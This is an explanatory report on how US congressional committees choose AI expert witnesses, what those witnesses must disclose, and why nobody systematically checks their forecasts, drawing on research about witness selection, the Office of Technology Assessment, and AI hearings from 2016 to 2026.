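# How legislators choose which AI experts to believe, and whether anyone checks the experts' predictions

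## How does expert advice on AI reach a legislator?

Legislatures in many countries are writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI), but few legislators have worked in the field. They depend on experts: company executives, academics, think-tank researchers, officials, lobbyists and their own staff. Some of the experts' advice describes what AI systems can do now, and much of the rest is prediction. A legislator who cannot judge a prediction has to decide how far to trust the person who makes it. This is easiest to observe in the US Congress, which takes much of its advice in public and publishes the transcripts.

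*Hearings on the Hill*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, opens with a March 2020 hearing at which Senator Lamar Alexander called four senior health officials to testify on the new coronavirus. He went through their experience with Ebola and earlier epidemics, and said that people with such backgrounds ought to be able to provide accurate information. Legislators also infer reliability from careers when the subject is AI. When Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced three AI experts in July 2023, in the hearing printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he left out the awards of one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, saying the list would probably take the rest of the afternoon. Such advice can end up in legislation. Ban and colleagues recount that at another AI hearing two months later, Blumenthal said he could tie the proposals in his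 legislative framework to specific comments by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and other witnesses.

### The channels

The most visible channel is a committee hearing, where a group of legislators responsible for one area of law takes written and spoken statements from invited witnesses. Experts also give advice in meetings that are not transcribed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023 that his company had already briefed a number of government officials on its study of AI and biological weapons. In July 2025 a House Oversight Committee notice, *Chair Mace Announces Bipartisan Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence*, invited members to watch Anthropic and two other companies demonstrate their products. Lobbyists provide information along with their requests, and Ban, Park and You note in *How Are Politicians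 Informed?* that theorists have long treated supplying information as a form of lobbying. Advisory panels, which are standing or temporary groups of appointed outsiders, mostly give their advice in written reports.

Congress also employs its own experts. The Congressional Research Service, its nonpartisan research staff, writes background reports for members and committees. Congress also had an agency for scientific and technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995 under a new Republican majority. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on information from inside Congress invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the closure. Committees seem to need some expertise of their own to seek out more.

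Advice from most of these sources reaches members through the committee's staff, who find the witnesses, summarise the testimony and often draft members' questions.

### One hearing from start to finish

On 17 September 2025, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform met to discuss the future of AI. Its chair, Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, chose the subject. The committee wanted predictions: its memo to members before the hearing said they would explore "potential futures as predicted by experts in the field" (House Oversight Committee, 2025).

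Committee staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them before inviting anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Sometimes a committee tries to cover all reasonable points of view, and sometimes it wants witnesses for only one. In the Senate, staff send the chair a memorandum that lists possible witnesses, the hearing's expected outcome and its "political considerations", according to the preparation checklist in the Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Members of the majority party may recommend names, but the chair decides and sends a formal letter of invitation. Ban and colleagues point out that a committee at this stage cannot be sure of much about a witness, such as their ideology, but anyone can see which organisation the witness works for.

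The minority party normally gets a witness too. Since 1971 House rules have entitled it to call witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of its committee members ask the chair before the hearing ends. Minority members seldom invoke the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls it a "backstop" because the parties usually negotiate. At a hearing in September 2025, the minority's witness was Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The other two witnesses were Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, and Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank.

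The witnesses filed written statements in advance. At the hearing, Mace swore them in, told them that members had read the statements, and gave each of them five minutes to speak (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). Fabrizio described products already on the market and asked for a ten-year pause in enforcing state and local AI laws. Hammond spoke mostly about the speed of progress. Turner Lee wanted consumer protection and worker training, and said she was far more sceptical than others about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

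Members then had five minutes each to ask questions. Six of the subcommittee's ten members attended. Mace asked Hammond about the "singularity", which he explained as the point at which AI systems build their own successors. Elon Musk had named 2026 as a possible date. Hammond called that "pretty aggressive" and expected the singularity some time this decade. A few minutes later another member, John McGuire, mistakenly attributed the 2026 date to Hammond and asked the other two witnesses for their dates. Both thought it would take longer, and McGuire moved on to China.

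Five minutes is also too short for some answers. When Eric Burlison asked Fabrizio which specific rules she wanted in a federal privacy law, she offered to get back to him. Written questions are partly meant for such cases, and Mace gave members five legislative days (days on which the House sits) to send them. The printed record lists one set, from the senior Democrat, Shontel Brown, to Turner Lee, among documents that "may be available upon request". The Government Publishing Office then published the transcript, and the written statements went into an online repository. House committees customarily publish these records, although the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* notes that no rule requires them to print their hearings.

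### What a witness has to disclose

The House asks more of its witnesses than the Senate does. Its "Truth in Testimony" rule, clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI, applies to anyone who testifies in a nongovernmental capacity. In the version for the 2025–2026 Congress, which the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out, such a witness must attach to the written statement:

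- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grants or contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from foreign governments, that the witness or an organisation the witness represents received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing, with amounts and sources;
- a statement of whether the witness is a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

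The committee must publish all this a day before the witness appears if it can, and no later than a day after. The Natural Resources Committee also asks about litigation against the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee also asks about foreign contracts still under negotiation.

The disclosure can be very short. In his *Witness Disclosure Requirement* form for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Ramzanali (2025) gave his title as director of AI and technology policy, wrote that he represented himself, and answered "N/A" to the question about grants and payments. That answer may be complete and accurate, but the rule covers only money related to the hearing's subject. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group POGO, examined 21 appearances by experts from one think tank before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2016 and 2018. The experts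 reported no relevant money from foreign governments in 14 appearances and some in six, and one form was missing. POGO complained that foreign donors could have interests in US policy that the rule did not fully capture.

The only document the Senate requires from witnesses chamber-wide is a written statement. Under paragraph 4(b) of Senate Rule XXVI, witnesses must file it at least one day before appearing, unless the chair and the senior minority member agree to waive the requirement. The Appropriations Committee is exempt. The rule was still in force in May 2026, according to the guide to witness testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), which adds that committees' own rules usually set the deadline at 24 to 72 hours ahead. Paragraph 4(b) does not mention funding or a curriculum vitae.

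Neither chamber's rule requires witnesses to disclose their past predictions. An aide could look for old forecasts in the publications listed on a witness's curriculum vitae. Staff can also ask about them when they interview a candidate, but official guidance does not suggest this. The Congressional Research Service's checklist for Senate staff covers details such as cups of water and nameplates for the witness table, but has no item for earlier predictions. The oath requires witnesses only to say what they believe to be true, so a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong does not violate it.

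### Fact, forecast and recommendation

A witness's five minutes usually mix statements that need different kinds of checking. Hammond's opening statement is an example. He reported that METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, had found that the length of task an AI agent can perform doubles roughly every four to seven months. He added that OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle tasks that take human engineers two hours and 17 minutes. These are factual claims that an aide could have verified the same afternoon by reading METR's results.

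Hammond then forecast that, if the trend continued, in roughly eight to 14 months agents would be able to do tasks that take a person an eight-hour working day. Two doublings turn two hours and 17 minutes into a little over nine hours, and at four to seven months each, they take eight to 14 months. Nobody at the hearing could check the forecast, but anyone could by the end of November 2026, when the whole period would have passed.

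Hammond then advised the government to treat real-time monitoring of the most advanced AI as a national security imperative. Later events alone can't prove this recommendation right or wrong, because it rests only partly on forecasts. It also depends on what the monitoring would cost and what a government ought to care about, so a legislator can accept every number Hammond gave and still vote against it.

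Someone who reports METR's findings correctly also sounds credible about where the trend is going, but forecasting takes a different skill. Forecasts in testimony tend to leave out details needed to check them later. Hammond did not say in his oral statement how often an agent must succeed at an eight-hour task to count as able to do it. An agent that succeeds half the time will arrive well before one that hardly ever fails.

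Amodei's testimony of July 2023 has the same structure, but its forecast is harder to check. He said that AI tools could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He forecast "a substantial risk" that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years, and recommended, among other measures, a testing and auditing regime for new models. The forecast was about what AI systems could do, so the absence of an attack by 2026 would not refute it. To check it, somebody would have to decide what result would count and then test the systems. Sceptics' forecasts can be just as hard to check. When Turner Lee told McGuire that the singularity would "take longer", she gave no date by which she could turn out to be wrong.

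### Track record and calibration

A person's track record is the full list of their forecasts that events have since settled, including the misses. Settling a forecast, or resolving it, means applying a rule that somebody fixed before the outcome was known. An exchange between Mace and Hammond shows why both parts of the definition matter. Asked what it would take for AI to create its own AI, Hammond recalled a 1999 book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and said that current trend lines suggested Kurzweil was "dead on". The forecast still looked plausible in 2025, which counts in Kurzweil's favour, but it had not resolved because 2029 had not arrived. A single prediction picked out because it seems to be going well is also not a track record without the others that Kurzweil made.

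Calibration applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the things they called 70% likely happened, and overconfident if only half of them did. Judging this takes many forecasts, because things that are 70% likely should fail to happen three times in ten, so one failure proves very little. Good calibration does not guarantee useful advice. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Measures such as the Brier score account for both calibration and how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

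Checking experts' predictions requires probabilities, which testimony seldom includes. Hammond told the House Oversight Committee that it was "now plausible" that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would appear by the end of 2025. That wording allowed him to claim success if they appeared without being proved wrong if they did not. None of the three witnesses gave a probability for any forecast in their opening statements.

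## Who gets invited to testify, and why?

To study how Congress picks its witnesses, Ban and colleagues gathered the names and affiliations of 755,540 people who testified at 74,082 hearings of House, Senate and joint committees between 1960 and 2018. They found that the kind of organisation a witness works for predicts how technical the testimony will be, and that party politics affects which kinds of organisation a committee invites. Their data don't cover whether witnesses had been right before, so the study can't show whether committees select for that.

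### Six decades of witnesses

To classify the witnesses, the researchers compiled a list of more than a million organisations from lobbying disclosures, records of political donors' employers, a directory of Washington representatives, and lists of federal agencies and foreign governments. They assigned each organisation to one of 18 types and matched witnesses to the list, partly with software and partly by hand. About 3% of witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

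Of the rest, 25% were federal agency officials. State and local governments supplied 11%, Congress 10%, membership associations such as veterans' groups 9%, corporations 9%, and think tanks and universities together 8%. Business as a whole, including trade associations and farm groups, supplied 17%, about twice the share of think tanks and universities. The share from think tanks and universities has grown gradually, while the shares from membership associations and local governments have fallen. The mix also varies by committee. Agency officials dominate at Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, and business is strongly represented at Agriculture and at Energy and Commerce.

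These types are broad. Nicol Turner Lee and Samuel Hammond would both count as think-tank witnesses, though they disagreed in September 2025 about how soon AI would match human abilities.

Congress hears far fewer witnesses than it did in the 1970s, so committees depend more on each one. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in 1977 and 1978, and the Senate's number peaked at 17,027 in 1973 and 1974. By 2017 and 2018, Congress was hearing about a fifth as many, although the records for those two years are incomplete. Ban and colleagues suggest several causes but don't test them. A 1974 reform probably increased the number of subcommittees, and therefore of hearings, and a 1995 reform sharply reduced the number of subcommittees. Party leaders have also taken power from committee chairs, and members spend more time raising money.

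### Affiliation and analytical information

The researchers, like the committees, could more easily see where witnesses worked than what they believed. They considered estimating witnesses' ideology from campaign donations, but many witnesses and organisations had never donated, and the groups that had were more conservative than those that hadn't. They also had no usable way to measure the expertise of hundreds of thousands of people. A chair may well choose a witness for their reputation, or because an earlier appearance went well, but affiliation data would not show this.

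A witness's affiliation would matter little if all witnesses offered the same kind of testimony. To test whether they do, Ban and colleagues measured what the political scientist Kevin Esterling calls analytical information, meaning falsifiable statements about the policy under discussion, as opposed to anecdote or personal experience. For example, an official who estimates what a flood barrier would cost provides more analytical information than a resident who describes losing a house.

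The measure is the proportion of a witness's words that match 134 keyword stems the researchers drew up, including "cost", "percent", "risk" and "predict". They applied it to House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Bureaucrats and witnesses from think tanks and universities had the highest proportions, while private citizens and representatives of religious institutions had the lowest. The differences are small in absolute terms. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, a bureaucrat would use about 32 more keywords than a private citizen.

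To check the keyword measure, two student assistants compared pairs of paragraphs from testimony and chose the more analytical one in each pair. Their judgements correlated at 0.6 with the measure, according to the study's online appendix, *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?*. That is good enough for comparing large groups but not for judging one person. One of the highest-scoring statements in the appendix is "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs". Another is a forecast that something "would increase confidence, lower expected tax rates, and lower real interest rates". A witness with a high score talks in terms that somebody could check, but the score doesn't depend on whether the witness's predictions come true.

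We also can't infer much about an individual witness from their affiliation. In the appendix's statistical model, the witness's type, the committee, the issue, the period and nine other variables together account for about 15% of the variation in keyword share. Some of the rest is noise, because keyword share is a crude measure, but much of it is probably due to real differences between people with the same kind of employer.

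*Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban and colleagues, reports that in House hearings on climate change, the types of witness who gave the most analytical testimony also cited the most research. The book also says that testimony becomes less analytical as a committee becomes more polarised, and more analytical when more members attend and speak. The appendix to the earlier article gives weaker support for both patterns, because it finds that attendance and polarisation are related to the number of keywords a witness used but not to the keywords' share of the testimony.

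### How party politics changes the witness list

Political scientists explain hearings in two main ways. On the informational account, legislators hold hearings to learn what a policy will do. On the partisan account, the majority already knows what it wants and uses witnesses to make the case in public. Ban and colleagues argue that committees do both, and that partisan incentives determine how much of each. They derived three hypotheses from this argument and tested them on House hearings about legislation.

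One hypothesis is that a committee's choice of witnesses depends on its intent. A chair who has not yet committed to a bill is free to learn, and should invite people with analytical information. Once there is a bill to defend, the chair needs to know who supports it and whether it can pass, and should invite more of the groups it would affect. A second hypothesis is that committees invite fewer bureaucrats under divided government, when the president's party does not control the House. Bureaucrats know most about how policies work in practice, but they answer to a president the majority opposes. A third hypothesis concerns cuts to Congress's own expertise.

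The table gives the appendix's estimates for bills and divided government, in percentage points, adjusted for differences between committees, issues and periods. Its average shares differ from those above because they cover only House hearings on legislation.

| Witness type | Average share of a hearing's witnesses | Change when the hearing considers a bill | Change under divided government |
|---|---|---|---|
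| Bureaucrats | 34.8% | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| Corporations | 8.1% | −1.6 | no clear change |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 | no clear change |
| Congress itself | 7.7% | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 | no clear change |
| Labour unions | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Committees invite about two more witnesses to hearings on a bill than to other hearings, and draw them from a wider range of organisations. Most of the changes in who testifies fit the hypothesis, with bureaucrats and researchers losing share and groups that speak for many members gaining it. The largest increase, in witnesses from Congress itself, fits less well. These witnesses include staff of bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office, whose testimony is highly analytical, so committees with a bill are not simply replacing analysts with interest groups.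 Chairs also choose whether to attach a bill to a hearing, so the estimates do not prove that the bill caused these differences.

Under divided government, the bureaucrats' share falls by about 7.5% of its usual level, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by more than 20%. Academics and think-tank researchers therefore get more invitations because of an election result, not a change in their expertise. The appendix splits issues by how often the president mentioned them in State of the Union addresses. Divided government lowers the bureaucrats' share by about 2.9 percentage points on the issues mentioned more often and by about 1.3 points on the others, where the effect is statistically weak. In a follow-up paper on federal agencies, Ban, Park and You (2022) concluded that divided government was the main influence on the exchange of information between bureaucrats and Congress.

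Which party has the majority matters less. Democratic majorities invite more witnesses from unions and fewer from trade associations, as one would expect given the party's allies, but the study found no clear difference in the share of bureaucrats or researchers.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In a 1963 speech, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees often got their expert advice on a scientific programme from the people who had thought of it, "the very scientists who will spend the money" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*). He wanted Congress to have its own scientific advisers. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide it with "competent, unbiased information" about the effects of technology.

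The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 200 employees and a budget of about $22 million in its final year, according to AIP (2007). It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents over its lifetime, on subjects from national security to health care. A bipartisan board drawn from both chambers oversaw it. Committees could request a report, but individual members could not. *The OTA Legacy*, which the office published as it closed, distinguishes its work from that of two other agencies. The General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes and the Congressional Research Service answered questions quickly, while the OTA went into more technical depth. OTA staff also helped committees make sense of scientific research and choose between competing expert opinions, a task legislators now face with AI.

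Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment said that its reports cost too much and took too long to be useful to legislators, and that some were biased. In the 1994 elections, the Republicans won the House for the first time in four decades, on a promise to shrink the government. In the final debate over the office, critics mainly argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an account from the time, records the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. Congress stopped the funding, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

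Ban and colleagues cite the drop in technical witnesses at the committees that had relied on the office as evidence for their third hypothesis. Those committees might instead have invited more outside scientists to make up for the loss. The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out.

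The two House committees most affected were Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology. They had requested 55 reports from the OTA between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee had requested one. In the three two-year Congresses before the OTA closed, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities followed the same trend in these two committees as in a comparison group of less dependent ones. After the closure, the share in the two dependent committees was lower, relative to the comparison group, by 4.6 percentage points in 1995–1996, 1.7 points in 1997–1998 and 3.7 points in 1999–2000. Even the smallest of these drops is nearly a quarter of the pre-closure average of 7.3%. The two committees also heard roughly two fewer witnesses per hearing in 1995–1996, but that difference faded.

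Two committees are a very small group, and the estimate would also include the effects of anything else that happened only to them in 1995, such as new chairs with different interests. The same reform cut committee staff throughout the House. Ban and colleagues think this may be one reason the two committees could not make up for the loss, so the estimate may partly reflect a shortage of staff to do the searching.

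### What replaced it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took over some of the OTA's work. Congress began directing it to build up technology assessment in 2002, and it had produced 16 assessments by 2019, the Congressional Research Service reports. The new programme was clearly much smaller than the OTA, though the totals are not directly comparable because the OTA's 750 documents include many shorter papers. In 2019 the GAO opened an office for science and technology with 49 analysts and announced plans to expand to 140.

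Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget didn't include the money. Representative Mark Takano and other members requested the same amount in May 2025, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*.

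Two newer proposals would set up a different body. One is the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that the federal National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published in July 2026. It would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The leaders of the two chambers would appoint the adviser for five years from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from the GAO's technology office. Any member could ask for an assessment, which the OTA did not allow, and committees could get help with hiring technical staff. The office would also hold monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries", so Bartlett's complaint might apply to it too. The office's listed functions do not include vetting witnesses or following up on their forecasts.

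The other proposal came in October 2026, when five House members from both parties led a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the bill as one more attempt to revive the OTA, this time to help lawmakers deal with AI.

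### Which research reaches the committee

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 committee documents, mostly from 1995 onwards. The documents included hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements, so the citations partly reflect whom the majority party invited. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited an average of 196 more papers in the following two-year term.

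The parties also cite different papers. Both parties had cited 31% of the papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, compared with the roughly 59% expected if citation had nothing to do with party. Differences in the subjects that the parties care about explain only part of this gap. When the researchers paired documents with nearly identical titles, they still found little overlap. In one pair about the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited work on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while a right-leaning one cited work almost entirely on jobs. Only one of their 62 sources appeared in both documents. A legislator who read only one of them could have received accurate but incomplete evidence.

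Computer science, which includes much of AI research, is among the fields where the two parties are least likely to cite the same papers. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that both parties cited computer science papers only 20–25% as often as chance would predict, compared with roughly half as often in economics and energy. The papers that both parties do cite tend to be older and better known among scientists. AI changes every few months, so a witness testifying about it can seldom rely on such papers.

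Trust may be part of the explanation. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among the Democrats, 96% at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of the Republicans. Another possible explanation is that scientists, who mostly vote Democratic, study more of the questions that Democrats want answered.

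### A search for information or a case for a position?

Committees seem to use hearings both to learn and for show. They hear more bureaucrats and researchers when they have no bill to promote, which suggests that they want information. But the majority also hears fewer of the best-informed witnesses because the other party has won the presidency, which is hard to explain if learning is the only aim. The balance seems to vary by subject. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) analysed nearly 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that the quality of the information committees obtained fell rapidly in some policy areas and much less in others.

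Furnas and colleagues tested whether Republicans cite less science because they use more of their hearings for political messaging. The citation gap between the parties was about the same on highly politicised issues as on others, and both parties held hearings on such issues at similar rates. A preliminary analysis also found that Republican committees did not rely more on witnesses who worked outside research. Political messaging therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap, but the tests don't show whether members learn anything from the research they hear.

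The evidence is weakest on one-sided expertise. A chair can fill a hearing with highly analytical researchers, each chosen because their conclusions are already known. The keyword measure would rate such a hearing as informative, and the 18 witness types would not reveal the selection. Ban, Park and You themselves write in *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025) that legislators choose witnesses who "align with their legislative goals and political interests". The partisan account therefore probably explains more of the choice between individual experts than the figures on witness types suggest.

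The reason for inviting a witness affects who would want to check the witness's earlier predictions. A committee that is still deciding what to think would benefit from knowing which of two experts had been right more often. A chair who is building a case already knows what the witness will say, and the witness's failed forecasts matter mainly if an opponent brings them up. The other party's staff would have the best reason to look for those failures, and little reason to mention the forecasts that came true.

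## Who has Congress heard on AI?

Congress has heard about AI mostly from people who build or sell it and from university researchers. The mix has varied a lot depending on who called the meeting. In 2026, one senator invited companies to share their success stories, and another invited people who took AI's dangers seriously, hoping to persuade colleagues to do the same. Organizers usually justify their choices by citing a guest's job, reputation or first-hand knowledge. In the announcements and letters quoted below, no organizer mentions how a guest's earlier predictions turned out.

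### Before and after ChatGPT

Senator Ted Cruz described a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on 30 November 2016 as Congress's first on AI. The witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Greg Brockman of OpenAI (then less than a year old), the head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, a NASA scientist and a cancer researcher. In 2018 Representative Will Hurd, who has a computer science degree, held three House hearings on AI. He seems to have grouped witnesses by type of institution, with companies and computer scientists at the first hearing, federal agencies at the second, and a trade association, OpenAI and two policy researchers at the third.

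Congressional interest in AI grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chamber of Progress' *New Research Examines 2023 AI Hearings* (2023) analysed 28 AI hearings held in 2023. The group, a policy coalition with technology companies as partners, used an AI model to sort what legislators talked about. Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and jobs. Legislators with such different concerns would probably want different experts, but the group did not sort the witnesses.

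### The Senate Judiciary hearings

The best-known series is *Oversight of AI*, six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal held between May 2023 and September 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, recorded each witness's affiliation and read 15 hours of testimony for recurring ideas. She is openly critical of the industry, endorses the view that "AI" is a marketing term, and thinks the hearings neglected harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and energy use.

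Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, and at one point puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. Her appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses. Grouping them by the labels she gives them there produces this count:

| Leach's label | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tech industry only | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) | 8 |
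| Tech industry and academia or research | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell | 3 |
| Formerly tech industry | Helen Toner, William Saunders | 2 |
| Academia, with no tech industry label | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris | 4 |
| Media companies and associations | Danielle Coffey, Curtis LeGeyt, Roger Lynch | 3 |
| Government | David Scanlan | 1 |

The industry's share is therefore 38% if only the first row counts and 62% if every past or present tie does. Counting Harris's past work at Meta would raise the higher figure to two-thirds. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong for any of these figures, but the panels were unusual for Congress. Ten of the 21 witnesses (48%) worked for companies: the eight in the first row, Mitchell, and Lynch of the publisher Condé Nast. In Ban and colleagues' data for 1960 to 2018, corporations supplied only 9% of witnesses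 and federal agencies 25%. No federal official testified in the Judiciary series. Six hearings of one subcommittee are a small sample, and the subcommittee may have heard from officials in other ways.

A tie to the industry is also a poor guide to what a witness thinks of it. Marcus is a prominent critic of the leading AI companies. Saunders resigned from OpenAI over its approach to safety, and Toner voted to dismiss Altman while on its board. Ahmed, Colman and Gupta run small companies that sell tools for detecting deepfakes, so they stand to gain from some rules that a larger AI company might oppose.

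The subcommittee seems to have chosen many of these people to fit a hearing's topic. All four witnesses at the hearing on "insiders' perspectives" had worked at an AI company or sat on the board of one. Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, testified about election deepfakes three months after voters there received calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. For the general hearings, the subcommittee invited the heads of leading companies and famous scientists. Blumenthal joked about the length of Bengio's list of awards when he introduced him, which suggests that reputation mattered in choosing these witnesses.

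Leach focuses on what senators learned from the witnesses. She finds three ideas that industry representatives put forward and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. She supports each idea with quotations she considers representative, but does not report how often each came up.

Her evidence is strongest on the benefits. In May 2023 Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added that current systems could not. Two months later Blumenthal mentioned "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification, which made the forecast sound more like a fact. Optimism also came from outside the industry. At the July hearing Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development,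 estimated the cash value of human-level AI at no less than $14 quadrillion.

The order of events doesn't fit the claim that senators picked up the other two ideas from the witnesses. Leach quotes Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, four months later. Senator Chris Coons talked about AI and Chinese values at the first hearing, almost a year before Gupta warned senators against the Chinese approach at the fifth. The transcripts show that senators and executives agreed on a good deal, but not who persuaded whom, since the senators could have heard these ideas from companies in private or in the press, or could have held them already.

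### Closed forums and a task force

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings could not produce a policy on AI, because each member has only a few minutes and members often ask about different subjects. He and three other senators, two of them Republicans, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Schumer's stated aim was to get people who disagreed into one room. More than 150 guests took part. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and Bill Gates came to the first forum, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates, and more than 60 senators came to listen.

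The forums' organisers kept the press and public out. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, skipped the first forum and objected to taking private advice from the heads of the largest technology companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also complained that the forums were closed.

Schumer's forum on catastrophic risks included experts who disagreed. One guest was Malo Bourgon, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects advanced AI to lead to human extinction unless governments stop its development. Another was the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who considers such fears greatly exaggerated. Few hearings have included both sides of that dispute. Schumer's office published the guests' written statements, so anyone can check the forecasts in them, but people who weren't in the room can't check what the guests said aloud because there is no public transcript.

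In February 2024, the House's Republican and Democratic leaders appointed a task force of 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a degree in computer science, led it. The task force consulted more than 100 experts before it reported in December 2024. Obernolte and Lieu had enough technical training to judge some of the answers for themselves, which made the House a little less dependent on the experts.

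### The convener's choice

Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025, and their first AI hearings were largely about competition with China and the electricity that data centres need. The House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Announces Hearing to Examine America’s Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named three witnesses for a hearing on 1 April: the president of a data-centre trade association, the director of an energy research centre and the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank. Eight days later, another House committee also held a hearing on AI and energy, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). In May, Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee heard four company executives, including Altman, on winning the AI race. In September, one of its subcommittees discussed the White House's AI Action Plan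 with Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership* indicates that he was chosen because senators wanted an update on the plan and he was one of the officials in charge of it.

In 2026 several conveners stated their aims in advance, which makes it possible to compare each aim with the guest list.

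Senator Ted Budd called a hearing for 3 March titled "Less Hype, More Help". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026) said the witnesses would "highlight real-world AI success stories". Three of the four worked for companies that sell AI for radiology, factories and robots, and the fourth was Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution. Cruz, who chairs the full committee, said the witnesses were directly involved in putting AI to use.

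This was a reasonable panel for Budd's purpose, since a company knows better than most outsiders what its product does, but a company also has a reason to leave out the failures. According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), Brittany Ng of Siemens said that industrial AI had halved machine downtime, and Muro pointed out that the government had missed its own goal for funding AI research. A group that wanted formal safety standards had to send its comments in writing. In his opening statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Budd thanked the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Tammy Baldwin, among others, for helping to put the hearing together.

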